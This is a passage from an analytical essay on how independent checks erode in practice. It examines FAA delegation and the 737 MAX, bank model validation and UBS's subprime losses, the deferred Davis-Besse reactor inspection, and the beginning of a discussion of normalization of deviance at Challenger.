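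The U.S. Department of Transportation's committee also pointed to the safety record. Deaths on American carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Delegation evidently didn't prevent this fall, but technology, training and other oversight improved over the same years, so the figures don't establish that delegation helped. They also exclude the two MAX crashes, because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines.

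A better defence of delegation is that several of the failures did not depend on it. FAA employees approved the removal of MCAS from the manual without knowing about its redesign, which Boeing had not disclosed to them. The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in favour of Boeing, for instance over lightning protection on the 787. Fear of speaking up was present at the FAA as well as at Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from February 2020, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety issues.

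The FAA had too few engineers to take over the checks it delegated to Boeing, though its own staff would have been more independent. Its 24 engineers oversaw five families of Boeing aircraft, and 1,500 people at Boeing did the delegated checks. If the FAA had ended delegation without hiring more staff, it would have had to drop most of the checks or delay every aircraft for years.

Delegation therefore looks like a contributing cause. It put the people who noticed the danger under the authority of Boeing, which wanted to keep to its schedule, and left the FAA dependent on them to report it. But Boeing's failure to describe the redesigned system would have misled an FAA reviewer too. This was only partly erosion in the sense used earlier, because while the FAA weakened its own check without knowing what it was giving up, some people at Boeing deliberately tried to attract less scrutiny.

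### Compliant and unsafe

In January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA's Boeing oversight office began a review of MCAS that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, gave the agency its first complete picture of how the system worked. A draft dated February 8 reported no violations of the regulations and nothing that required corrective action, though it questioned some assumptions about pilots. The second aircraft crashed a month later, before the FAA had finished the report.

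This suggests that having the FAA do the checking itself would not have been enough. Its engineers now had the information, and one aircraft had already crashed, but they were checking whether Boeing had complied with the rules, which is a narrower question than whether the aircraft was safe. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took the crashes of two aircraft of a compliant design as clear evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

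According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's committee, the rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for combinations of mechanical and human failure. The process for changed designs was good at checking separate changes, but less good at checking how they worked together. Some of the guidance on safety assessment was so out of date that the Joint Authorities Technical Review called it "geriatric".

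The reviewers were not sure that the MAX had complied in the first place. Boeing had classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing's analysis met this limit by multiplying the system's probability of failure by the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, which it put at one in 1,000. The system itself could then have a failure probability as high as one in 10,000. The reviewers thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights. They also thought MCAS might count as part of a system for identifying stalls, in which case its vulnerability to a single failure would not have met the accepted guidance.

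If the reviewers were right, a stricter reading of the existing rules might have caught the fault, but if the FAA's draft was right, only better rules would have. Either way, having an FAA employee complete the same checklist instead of a Boeing employee would not have been enough.

### Taking authority back and returning it

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more direct control over it. The FAA must approve the individual members of ODA units and assign its own advisers to stay in contact with them. The agency may not delegate the certification of a safety-critical design feature until it has verified the assumptions about how people will behave. The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and called for a safety analysis of the whole aircraft when a design is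 changed.

The FAA was slow to carry this out. The Senate Commerce Committee reported a year later that the agency had missed the September 2021 deadline for reviewing its own staffing and still had only 25 engineers and technical project managers overseeing Boeing's 1,500 people. The FAA's Boeing office was also investigating continued undue pressure on ODA staff.

The FAA acted faster on finished aircraft. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, because workers had put it back without the bolts that should have held it. The FAA itself had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate without catching the defect. The cabin lining hides the bolts by the end of production,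 so an inspector needs to check them earlier.

The FAA gave a similar reason for returning some of the work to Boeing. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The FAA (2026) then restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026. It said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did.

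The comparison was sensible because the aircraft came from the same factories in the same months, so there was little reason to expect those in Boeing's weeks to be better or worse. If inspectors on both sides recorded what they found, similar results would suggest that Boeing's inspectors were about as good at finding common faults.

However, the FAA did not assign aircraft at random. Everyone knew whose week it was, so Boeing could in principle have influenced which aircraft came up in which week. Its staff also knew that the company's authority depended on the results, and they may be less careful now that this authority has been restored. The announcement gives neither the number of findings nor the method of counting them. If most findings came from FAA inspectors watching assembly, they would measure how well Boeing built its aircraft but not how well it checked them. Repeating a random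 sample of each side's inspections, as the engineers in Gujarat did with audits, would have been a stronger test.

Rare faults are also a problem, as they were with Alaska Airlines' five maintenance histories. If each side certified 150 aircraft and one in 500 had a serious hidden fault, there would be a 55% chance that neither side had a faulty aircraft. In that case, their records would look the same even if one side's inspectors would have missed the fault every time.

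The comparison also covered only finished aircraft. Inspectors from Boeing and the FAA could have alternated for years on the original MAX without finding anything wrong with MCAS, because every aircraft carried the software the FAA had approved. Design approval is a separate part of the ODA programme. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's authorization for three years in May 2025, before the alternating weeks began.

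## Loss of independent challenge: model validation in banks before 2008

A bank that buys a security for itself has a better reason to check it than most firms have to check what they sell, because the bank loses its own money if the security fails. In the cost rule, its share s of the damage is large. Yet in 2007 and the first half of 2008 the Swiss bank UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion, mostly on securities linked to American mortgages. Its risk controllers, auditors and models were at work throughout, but according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS did not know how large its exposure was until August 2007.

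### What a validator does

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as the value of a security. One common kind estimates value at risk (VaR). If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, the bank expects the portfolio to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred.

Model validation means checking that a model does what the bank relies on it to do. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, describes how this is done. Validators review the concept, asking for example whether it makes sense to treat house prices in Florida and Nevada as unrelated. While the model is in use, they watch for changes in products or markets that might make it unsuitable, and compare its estimates with those of other models. They also back-test it, which means comparing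 its past forecasts with what happened. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on two or three days in a trading year, so ten such days would suggest that the model is wrong. Back-testing is much less useful for losses that should occur once in thirty years, because few banks have enough data, so validating those estimates depends almost entirely on the conceptual review.

The guidance also gave the name "effective challenge" to what makes such a review worthwhile. The term means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. The Federal Reserve says that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, so even a brilliant validator does not provide it if the traders can ignore them.

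American regulators had asked for much of this long before the crisis. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validation in May 2000. *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) summarizes its main points: all financial models are subject to error, and qualified, independent people should look for the errors. The OCC did not supervise the stand-alone investment banks or the rating agencies, and Swiss regulators were the main supervisors of UBS, so not all of these firms were disregarding American guidance. But the international Basel Committee soon adopted similar requirements for banks' internal models, and every large bank must have known of the idea.

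The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, also described an exception in a footnote to its 2005 article *Model Governance*. It wrote that banks may have "compelling business reasons" to use a model before validating it, and gave the example of complex derivatives, whose valuation models were changing quickly. Managers were supposed to approve the exception, set a date for validation and limit trading volume in the meantime. These conditions were reasonable, but the exception applied to the newest products, where a model is most likely to be wrong and waiting loses the most business.

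*The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an editorial in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks had only a handful of validators and that traders often controlled the models they used. A trader who controls a model can choose the assumptions that determine how risky his own positions look. The editorial gives no staffing figures for the years before the crisis, but it reports that large banks validated up to 100 models a year before the 2011 guidance and nearly 300 a year some years later. Part of that increase probably came from a broader definition of a model.

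### Why the assumed correlation matters

Banks made mortgage securities by pooling home loans and dividing the income into slices, called tranches. Losses fall first on the junior tranches and reach the senior ones only after the junior ones are wiped out. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of securities, which before 2008 were often the riskier tranches of mortgage securities. The safety of a senior tranche depends on how likely each loan is to default and how likely the loans are to default together.

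Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting within a year, and a default wipes out the whole loan. The senior tranche loses money if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, this happens about once in 1,200 years. Now suppose that house prices fall in one year out of ten, chosen at random, and that more borrowers default in that year and fewer in the others.

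| Default rate in ordinary years | Default rate in a bad year | Correlation between defaults | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.08% |
| 9% | 19% | 0.01 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 55% | 0.25 | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes a loss on the senior tranche about 40 times as likely. At 0.25, a bad year brings about 55 defaults and destroys more than 40% of the tranche. Each loan has a 10% chance of default in every row, so someone who examines the loans one at a time cannot tell the rows apart.

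Recent data may not help either. Under the assumptions of the last row, there is a 59% chance that five consecutive years contain no bad year. An analyst with data from five such years would see about 5% of loans defaulting each year, with no sign that defaults cluster. He would conclude that the tranche was extremely safe, and a back-test on all his data would support that conclusion.

Most banks calculated these risks with the Gaussian copula, a formula that turns an assumed correlation into a range of losses for the whole pool. It treats the correlation as constant, a weakness that was already known. Brown and colleagues quote a Wired magazine account in which investment banks regularly asked Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, to explain the formula, and he warned them each time that it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. They also cite the hedge fund Long-Term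 Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998. The fund had assumed a correlation of about 96% between two kinds of bond, although the figure had been as low as 75% six years earlier.

### Failing loans that stayed in the pool

A formula for valuing a pool of mortgages can be no better than the information about the loans in it. Banks that bought mortgages to turn into securities hired outside firms to review samples of the loans. Clayton Holdings was the largest of these firms, its former president told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010), a statement by one of Clayton's senior vice presidents, describes the procedure. The client chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of a pool. Clayton's reviewers compared each loan with the lender's own guidelines and graded it, and the client could waive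 a failing grade. Clayton earned the same fee whatever grade it gave.

Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton reviewed more than 911,000 loans, of which 54% met the guidelines, according to HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks former Clayton exec says*. Another 28% failed outright, as a law firm reported in *Wall Street Knew 28% of the Loans Behind Mortgage Backed Securities (MBS)* (2010). The remaining 18% broke the guidelines but had compensating strengths. According to the commission's final report (2011), clients waived 39% of the failures, or about 11% of all the loans sampled.

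A waiver could be sensible. Beal told the commission that some failures were serious, such as a missing appraisal, and others trivial, such as a credit score of 640 where the lender required 650. She added that a failing grade did not mean the borrower was unlikely to pay.

Buying the loans outside the samples is harder to defend. Suppose a bank is buying 1,000 loans and has Clayton review 150 of them, chosen at random. About 42 fail. The bank waives 16 of these and sends back 26. It also buys all 850 unreviewed loans, of which about 238 would have failed at the same rate. The share of failing loans falls from 28% in the original pool to 26% in the loans the bank buys. If the bank instead sampled the loans that worried it most, the unreviewed loans would be somewhat better. Either way, a 28% failure rate was a strong reason to review more loans. Clients did sometimes enlarge the sample, but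 they also used the findings to negotiate a lower price. A lower price compensates the bank but not the investors who later buy the loans from it. Beal knew of no case in which investors or rating agencies received Clayton's reports on failing loans.

Clayton therefore had better incentives than Gujarat's auditors, whose clients wanted clean results. It evidently found many faults but lacked the influence to make anyone act on them.

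### Ratings above the model

Rating agencies used their own models to calculate how much of each collateralized debt obligation (CDO) could be rated AAA, the top rating. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the results of one leading agency's model with the ratings the agency gave 916 CDOs. The agency frequently rated a larger share AAA than its model supported. In their 2009 working paper, 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's results were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

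In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, it supported 42.6% and the agency awarded 69.4%. In the fifth where it allowed the largest share, about 85%, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs of very different quality therefore ended up with more similar AAA shares.

The agency later downgraded the CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the others. If experienced analysts had only been correcting an erratic model's lowest results, which would often be too low, those CDOs should have performed as well as the rest. Insurance and the experience of the CDO's managers did not explain the adjustments either. The Federal Reserve recommends using judgment alongside a model to make uncertain estimates more conservative, but these analysts mostly used it to make them less conservative.

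The agency also departed from its published default standards. Until April 2007, more than 90% of its AAA tranches met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. Competition among agencies may have contributed, since *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor had used more lenient assumptions.

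### UBS

UBS relied on these ratings instead of doing its own analysis. Its CDO desk assembled CDOs, sold the riskier tranches and kept many of the "super senior" tranches, which ranked above the other AAA tranches and paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. The desk also bought $20.8 billion of super senior tranches from other firms, according to the bank's report to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. By the summer of 2007 the bank held about $50 billion of them, and they produced about half of its total losses.

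The positions were almost invisible to senior managers. Because the tranches carried AAA ratings, UBS's systems treated them as adding nothing to VaR, so they did not appear in the main risk reports. The reports also left out any position that counted as hedged, even if the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* explains that the bank based its VaR calculations and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth". Risk managers had considered harsher assumptions but discarded them as unrealistic.

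UBS had several chances to notice the risk in its CDOs. It reviewed some hedging trades only after it already held the tranches they were meant to protect, which made the trades awkward to refuse. Internal auditors told a committee that a AAA-rated CDO, unlike an ordinary AAA bond, could deteriorate suddenly. The committee asked for a thorough analysis, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The bank's research analysts published warnings about subprime mortgages, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. UBS admitted that its risk controllers had failed to "challenge" the CDO desk sufficiently, according to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008).

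The investment bank was under clear commercial pressure. The board had publicly committed it to overtaking its direct competitors, and bonuses depended on gross revenue "with no formal account taken of the quality or sustainability of those earnings", in the words of the bank's report, quoted by Swissinfo. Traders found risk control tedious and obstructive. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought the controllers tended to work "as speedily and sparingly as possible" in response.

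The commission found no evidence that the controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus. UBS added to its super senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which would have been strange if its managers had known what was coming. This is close to a pure case of erosion. Without ever deciding to stop checking mortgage risk, UBS moved its money into securities that its checks could not assess, and the checks went on producing reassuring reports. But much of this account comes from UBS itself, which had good reason to blame poor organization rather than knowing recklessness, although the commission also made its own inquiries.

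Other banks faced the same market and did better. The Senior Supervisors Group, a committee of financial regulators from several countries, compared large firms in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (March 2008). The firms that avoided the worst losses had been sceptical of agency ratings and had kept staff who could assess the underlying loans. They used several measures of risk, with assumptions they could change, and shared bad news quickly between departments. Some sold a small part of a holding to find out what it was worth, which tested their valuation models directly. The regulators already knew which firms had lost the most, so they may have mistaken some luck for good practice. Still, competitive pressure evidently did not make the loss of these checks inevitable.

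### Pressure or shared belief?

The economists Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen doubt that bad incentives explain much of the crisis. In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), they argue that bankers and investors both wrongly believed that house prices would not fall far. If insiders had knowingly sold bad loans to ignorant buyers, the insiders should have come out ahead, but firms at the centre of the mortgage business suffered some of the largest losses.

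In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in 2008, published a forecast that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17% of its value if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. This was a good estimate of how bad things could get, but the analysts gave that scenario a probability of only 5%.

Consistent with this, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong found in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) that managers who worked on mortgage securities were no better at selling their own homes before the crash than comparable people outside the business.

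A firm's losses are weaker evidence about the people who ran it. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Lehman and the top five at Bear Stearns, which also collapsed, had together taken out about $2.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales since 2000. They lost a great deal on their remaining shares, but they had already been well paid for the earlier growth.

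Foote and his co-authors are probably right that most insiders believed house prices would keep rising. This weakens the claim that people saw the danger and suppressed it for money, but the case for independent challenge remains. The 5% probability was the sort of assumption a validator should question, and at UBS the people who might have questioned it had little time and little influence. Shared belief also doesn't explain the rating adjustments well, because analysts departed from their own agency's model, especially in the deals that most needed an adjustment. It explains the Clayton waivers better, because a bank that expects prices to rise will assume that a struggling borrower can always sell.

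The belief and the pressure probably reinforced each other. Rising prices made checks look wasteful, and because skipping them was profitable, nobody had a reason to ask how long prices would rise. But the argument made by Foote and his co-authors implies that independence can achieve only so much. A validator with her own budget who reports to the board may still have learned from the same five years of data as the traders.

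### JPMorgan in 2012

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their stricter guidance on April 4, 2011. It extended supervision beyond validation to the whole life of a model, including its development and use. Banks were to list all their models and review each at least once a year. The regulators noted that validation is especially important in calm periods, when risk estimates tend to become too optimistic.

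Ten months later, JPMorgan Chase approved a new VaR model for its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash and had built up a huge position in credit derivatives. According to the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), the office was over its VaR limit in January 2012. It was developing a new model that would show a lower figure, and its staff pressed the bank's Model Review Group to approve it quickly. The group had the independence that the guidance called for. It noticed that the model ran on spreadsheets and that people copied data between them by hand, but still approved it at the end of the month. The task force found some evidence that the group had hurried because of the pressure, and thought this might have made it more willing to overlook such flaws.

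One spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility that the model measured. Working a single example by hand would have made the error obvious. The bank first reported the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million. In May it went back to the old model, and the figure became $129 million. The derivatives eventually lost more than $6 billion.

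## Deferred inspection: the Davis-Besse reactor

JPMorgan's reviewers rushed their check of the new VaR model. An organization short of time can also defer a check while continuing the activity it was meant to check. In the winter of 2001–02, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, with the regulator's agreement, ran the reactor for seven weeks past the date by which the regulator had wanted an inspection. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of it.

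### Why waiting looks cheap

A manager who wants to cancel a check has to argue that it isn't worth its cost, but one who wants to defer it can agree that it is essential and argue only that a few more weeks won't matter. The check stays in the plan and the budget, so nobody seems to have given anything up. It will still find the fault unless something fails first, as happened on the Alaska Airlines aircraft that crashed in January 2000, before its next jackscrew measurement was due in March.

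Suppose a factory pipe has a hidden crack. The chance that it bursts is 0.1% in the first month after an inspection falls due, 0.2% in the second month, and so on. A burst would cost $1 billion. Delaying the inspection earns the factory $5 million a month because it can keep running.

| Month of delay | Chance of a burst that month | Expected damage that month | Chance of a burst so far |
|---|---|---|---|
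| 1 | 0.1% | $1 million | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.6% | $6 million | 2.1% |
| 12 | 1.2% | $12 million | 7.5% |
| 24 | 2.4% | $24 million | 26% |

A manager who knew these figures would inspect within five months, but he can learn about the crack only by inspecting. If he assumes that the risk stays at 0.1% a month, each month's delay appears to gain $4 million, or $48 million over a year. In fact, a year's delay earns at most $60 million and carries a 7.5% chance of losing $1 billion, an expected loss of $75 million. He will probably also draw the wrong lesson from experience, because the pipe has a better than 90% chance of surviving the year.

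Deferring an inspection erodes verification only if nobody knowingly accepted the added risk. Someone who has good evidence about a fault and decides to wait has deliberately cut back the check, perhaps sensibly. But the postponed inspection is often the main source of such evidence.

### Seven weeks

In a reactor like Davis-Besse's, high-pressure water carries heat away from the core. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. An 80-ton steel lid called the vessel head closes the top of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles passed through the head, most of them for the control rods that slow or stop the reaction.

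In February 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina noticed small deposits of boric acid around nine nozzles in a reactor vessel head. Two of the nozzles turned out to have cracks running almost halfway around them. Engineers already knew about lengthwise cracks, which leak. A crack that went all the way around was more dangerous, because pressure could force the nozzle out of the head and coolant would escape through the hole. The Oconee nozzles leaked less than a gallon a year, too little for instruments to give reliable warning, so workers had to shut the reactor down and inspect the nozzles to find such cracks.

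The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in August with Bulletin 2001-01, asking the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31, 2001, or to justify a later date. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

The NRC's staff were not persuaded, and on November 21 their executive director sent the commissioners a memo, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* (Travers, 2001), with a draft order to close the plant by the end of the year. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, so the staff considered it "highly probable" that Davis-Besse was leaking too, in breach of its licence. They found that the plant met only one of five safety principles, compliance with the existing inspection rules, and they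 considered those rules inadequate. The memo left room for FirstEnergy to supply new information.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reports in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC asked FirstEnergy at the end of November whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to shut down by February 16, to run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and to have someone in the control room ready to start emergency cooling by hand. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", but the staff thought that having someone dedicated to this task would reduce the risk significantly. The NRC accepted the offer in early December. The staff learned after agreeing to the delay that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

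The plant shut down in mid-February. In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle discovered a cavity in the head "by chance", according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through the full thickness of the carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining still held back the pressure, which it was not designed to do. The lining was three-sixteenths of an inch thick according to GAO, and about a quarter of an inch according to Nuclear Engineering International. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

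If the reactor head had given way, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

### The acid and the warning signs

When coolant leaks from a hot reactor, it usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do not corrode steel. But some of the leak may stay liquid, and as its water evaporates, the acid becomes more concentrated and far more corrosive. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, thought that concentrated liquid acid had attacked the steel at Davis-Besse beneath a dry crust. In tests that Westinghouse reported in 1987, boric acid ate away carbon steel at about 0.4 inches a month. At that rate it would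 get through the reactor head in less than a year and a half, but NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion at Davis-Besse had gone undetected for at least four years.

FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity leaked 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources and no leakage through the vessel itself, but nobody could apply the second limit without knowing where the water was coming from.

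There were many signs of a leak. In mid-1998 unidentified leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy traced most of the increase to a faulty valve and repaired it in 1999. The rate then stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, more than twice its earlier level, but the NRC judged the repair effective. Boric acid also coated the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before. Workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and the company came to treat this as routine maintenance. Radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. NRC inspection reports in 1999 described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel".

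Workers could inspect the head itself when the plant shut down to refuel, but only through small openings in the structure around it. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Ideastream's *davis besse documentary* (2002) that by 1998 the deposits were so thick that workers could not see the metal. An NRC official said in the same programme that plant staff had used crowbars to break off deposits. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO he would not have considered the condition significant at the time.

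People at the plant and the NRC blamed the deposits on leaking joints above the head. That was a reasonable explanation for some of the deposits, but acid from the joints also made the nozzles harder to check, because it hid any acid leaking from them. As early as 1993, the industry and the NRC had considered whether leaking nozzles could badly corrode a vessel head. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* records their conclusion that this was unlikely, because someone would detect the leaks first. By 2000, FirstEnergy's inspectors could not see 24 of the 69 nozzles.

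### What FirstEnergy told the regulator

FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports indicated that workers had cleaned the reactor head in 2000, but they had left some of the deposits because the restart schedule limited how much work they could do. In autumn 2001, while arguing to delay an inspection, the company told the NRC that it had examined 65 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000.

An NRC task force found that the company's answers to the bulletin were inconsistent with what it discovered. The task force thought the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner if it had been given accurate information. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, its largest fine ever, for the violations that led to the corrosion. The company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse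 Incident*.

The false information only partly excuses the NRC. Its staff already considered the records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections too poor to count, and FirstEnergy's own figures showed fewer visible nozzles at each inspection, presumably because the deposits were growing. But the NRC had long rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which meant fewer inspections and less scrutiny, and the inspectors who saw warning signs expected the company to deal with them.

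### Did money decide it?

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general reported that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He noted that the staff had considered the cost of an unscheduled shutdown, and that reducing unnecessary burdens on plants was one of the NRC's official goals. The staff had also drafted a well-supported shutdown order but never used it. He thought they had informally come to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, which was hard to get because confirming a leak meant shutting the reactor down.

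The NRC's chairman replied on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), calling most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the bulletin had always allowed a later date if a plant could justify it, and that the order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. The experts had agreed unanimously that seven more weeks posed no significant safety concern, and the cracks found when workers inspected the nozzles were within the range the staff had predicted. Meserve added that the staff had not known about the corrosion, and that blaming them for it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He conceded that they should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's safety measures.

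GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the inspector general's finding about money. The NRC had not documented the meeting where it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation. GAO's interviews also make the agreement look weaker than Meserve suggested. One official said he had favoured the order, and some staff were uneasy about the delay, although none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break.

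The two accounts can be reconciled, because the staff could have sincerely believed that the delay was safe and still agreed to it mainly because a shutdown was expensive. Waiting had no safety benefit, so its main appeal was presumably that it spared FirstEnergy an extra shutdown. Meserve's evidence counts against the charge that the staff knowingly sacrificed safety, but it doesn't show that cost was irrelevant.

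### The risk estimate

The NRC had also tried to calculate the risk of core damage. It put the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year, and used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 a year. Under its guidelines, the NRC would not normally approve a change that raised the risk of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 a year. GAO therefore concluded that the estimate was more than five times the guideline limit.

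NRC (2004) replied that this was only an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the plant for a year. It multiplied the annual figure by the fraction of a year the plant would run and got about 1 in 200,000, which its guidelines could permit. The staff had rounded seven weeks down to a tenth of a year, but the unrounded figure, nearer 1 in 140,000, falls in the same band. GAO's consultants compared this method to excusing someone who drives at 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time, and keeps the car parked otherwise, because his average speed is only 10. GAO also found no sign that the NRC had used the result as an annual rate before February 2004, more than two years after the decision.

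Both sides accepted that the estimate implied about a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage over the seven weeks. They disagreed about whether the limit applied to the rate of risk during those weeks or to the average over a year. The NRC was right that seven weeks is less dangerous than a year, but its method is poorly suited to deferral. If it judged each postponement separately, a plant could get seven in a row approved and run for almost a year at a rate the guidelines would normally forbid.

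A bigger problem was that the calculation covered only breaking nozzles and left out corrosion, which had nearly breached the vessel. The NRC answered that any such estimate depends on accurate information from the plant, and that the six similar reactors had only dry, harmless crystals on their heads. The consultants replied that the Westinghouse tests and French experience should have alerted the NRC. An internal NRC memo had already noted in 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but concluded that this was not a short-term problem, because some analyses suggested it would take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure.

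### What the delay shows about schedule pressure

The case does not show that NRC staff saw the corrosion and let the reactor run to save FirstEnergy money. The seven-week delay also did not create the cavity. The NRC pointed out that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same corrosion, so it would not have avoided most of the $640 million cost. GAO mainly criticized how the NRC had made the decision and, given what the agency knew, did "not necessarily question the decision" itself.

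The delay left the reactor dependent on the lining for seven more weeks. FirstEnergy's original plan would have added another six, and at the low end of the NRC's estimate the head would then have been about two weeks from failure. Nobody had weighed that risk. The staff thought they were postponing a search for cracks, and they were right about the cracks. But they were also postponing the only inspection likely to reveal anything else wrong with the head, and their estimate did not account for that. Verification eroded here even if everyone at the NRC acted in good faith.

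The evidence of schedule pressure is stronger for earlier years. FirstEnergy cut short the cleaning of the vessel head to restart on time. For more than a decade, mainly because of cost, it also put off a modification that would have let workers inspect and clean the head properly instead of reaching in through five-by-seven-inch openings. These decisions weakened every later inspection, and no regulatory deadline forced anyone to reconsider them. French regulators had been stricter about the same kind of cracking, requiring such extensive inspections that plant operators found it cheaper to replace their vessel heads.

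In February 2004 the NRC revised its guidance so that inspectors would assess how schedules affected the amount of work done during refuelling. It rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific rules for deciding when to shut a plant down, because it considered its existing guidance sufficient in the vast majority of situations.

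## Normalization of deviance: Challenger, Columbia and Starliner

At Davis-Besse, the company came to treat the acid on its air coolers, a warning sign, as a routine maintenance issue. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already coined the term "normalization of deviance" for this kind of change after studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

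### What the term means

The deviance in Vaughan's phrase begins when a part behaves in a way its designers did not expect, which engineers take as a warning. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how NASA engineers then analysed such "signals of potential danger" and reclassified them as an acceptable risk. If the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent. When the damage returned, people accepted it again, and over time they accepted more. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

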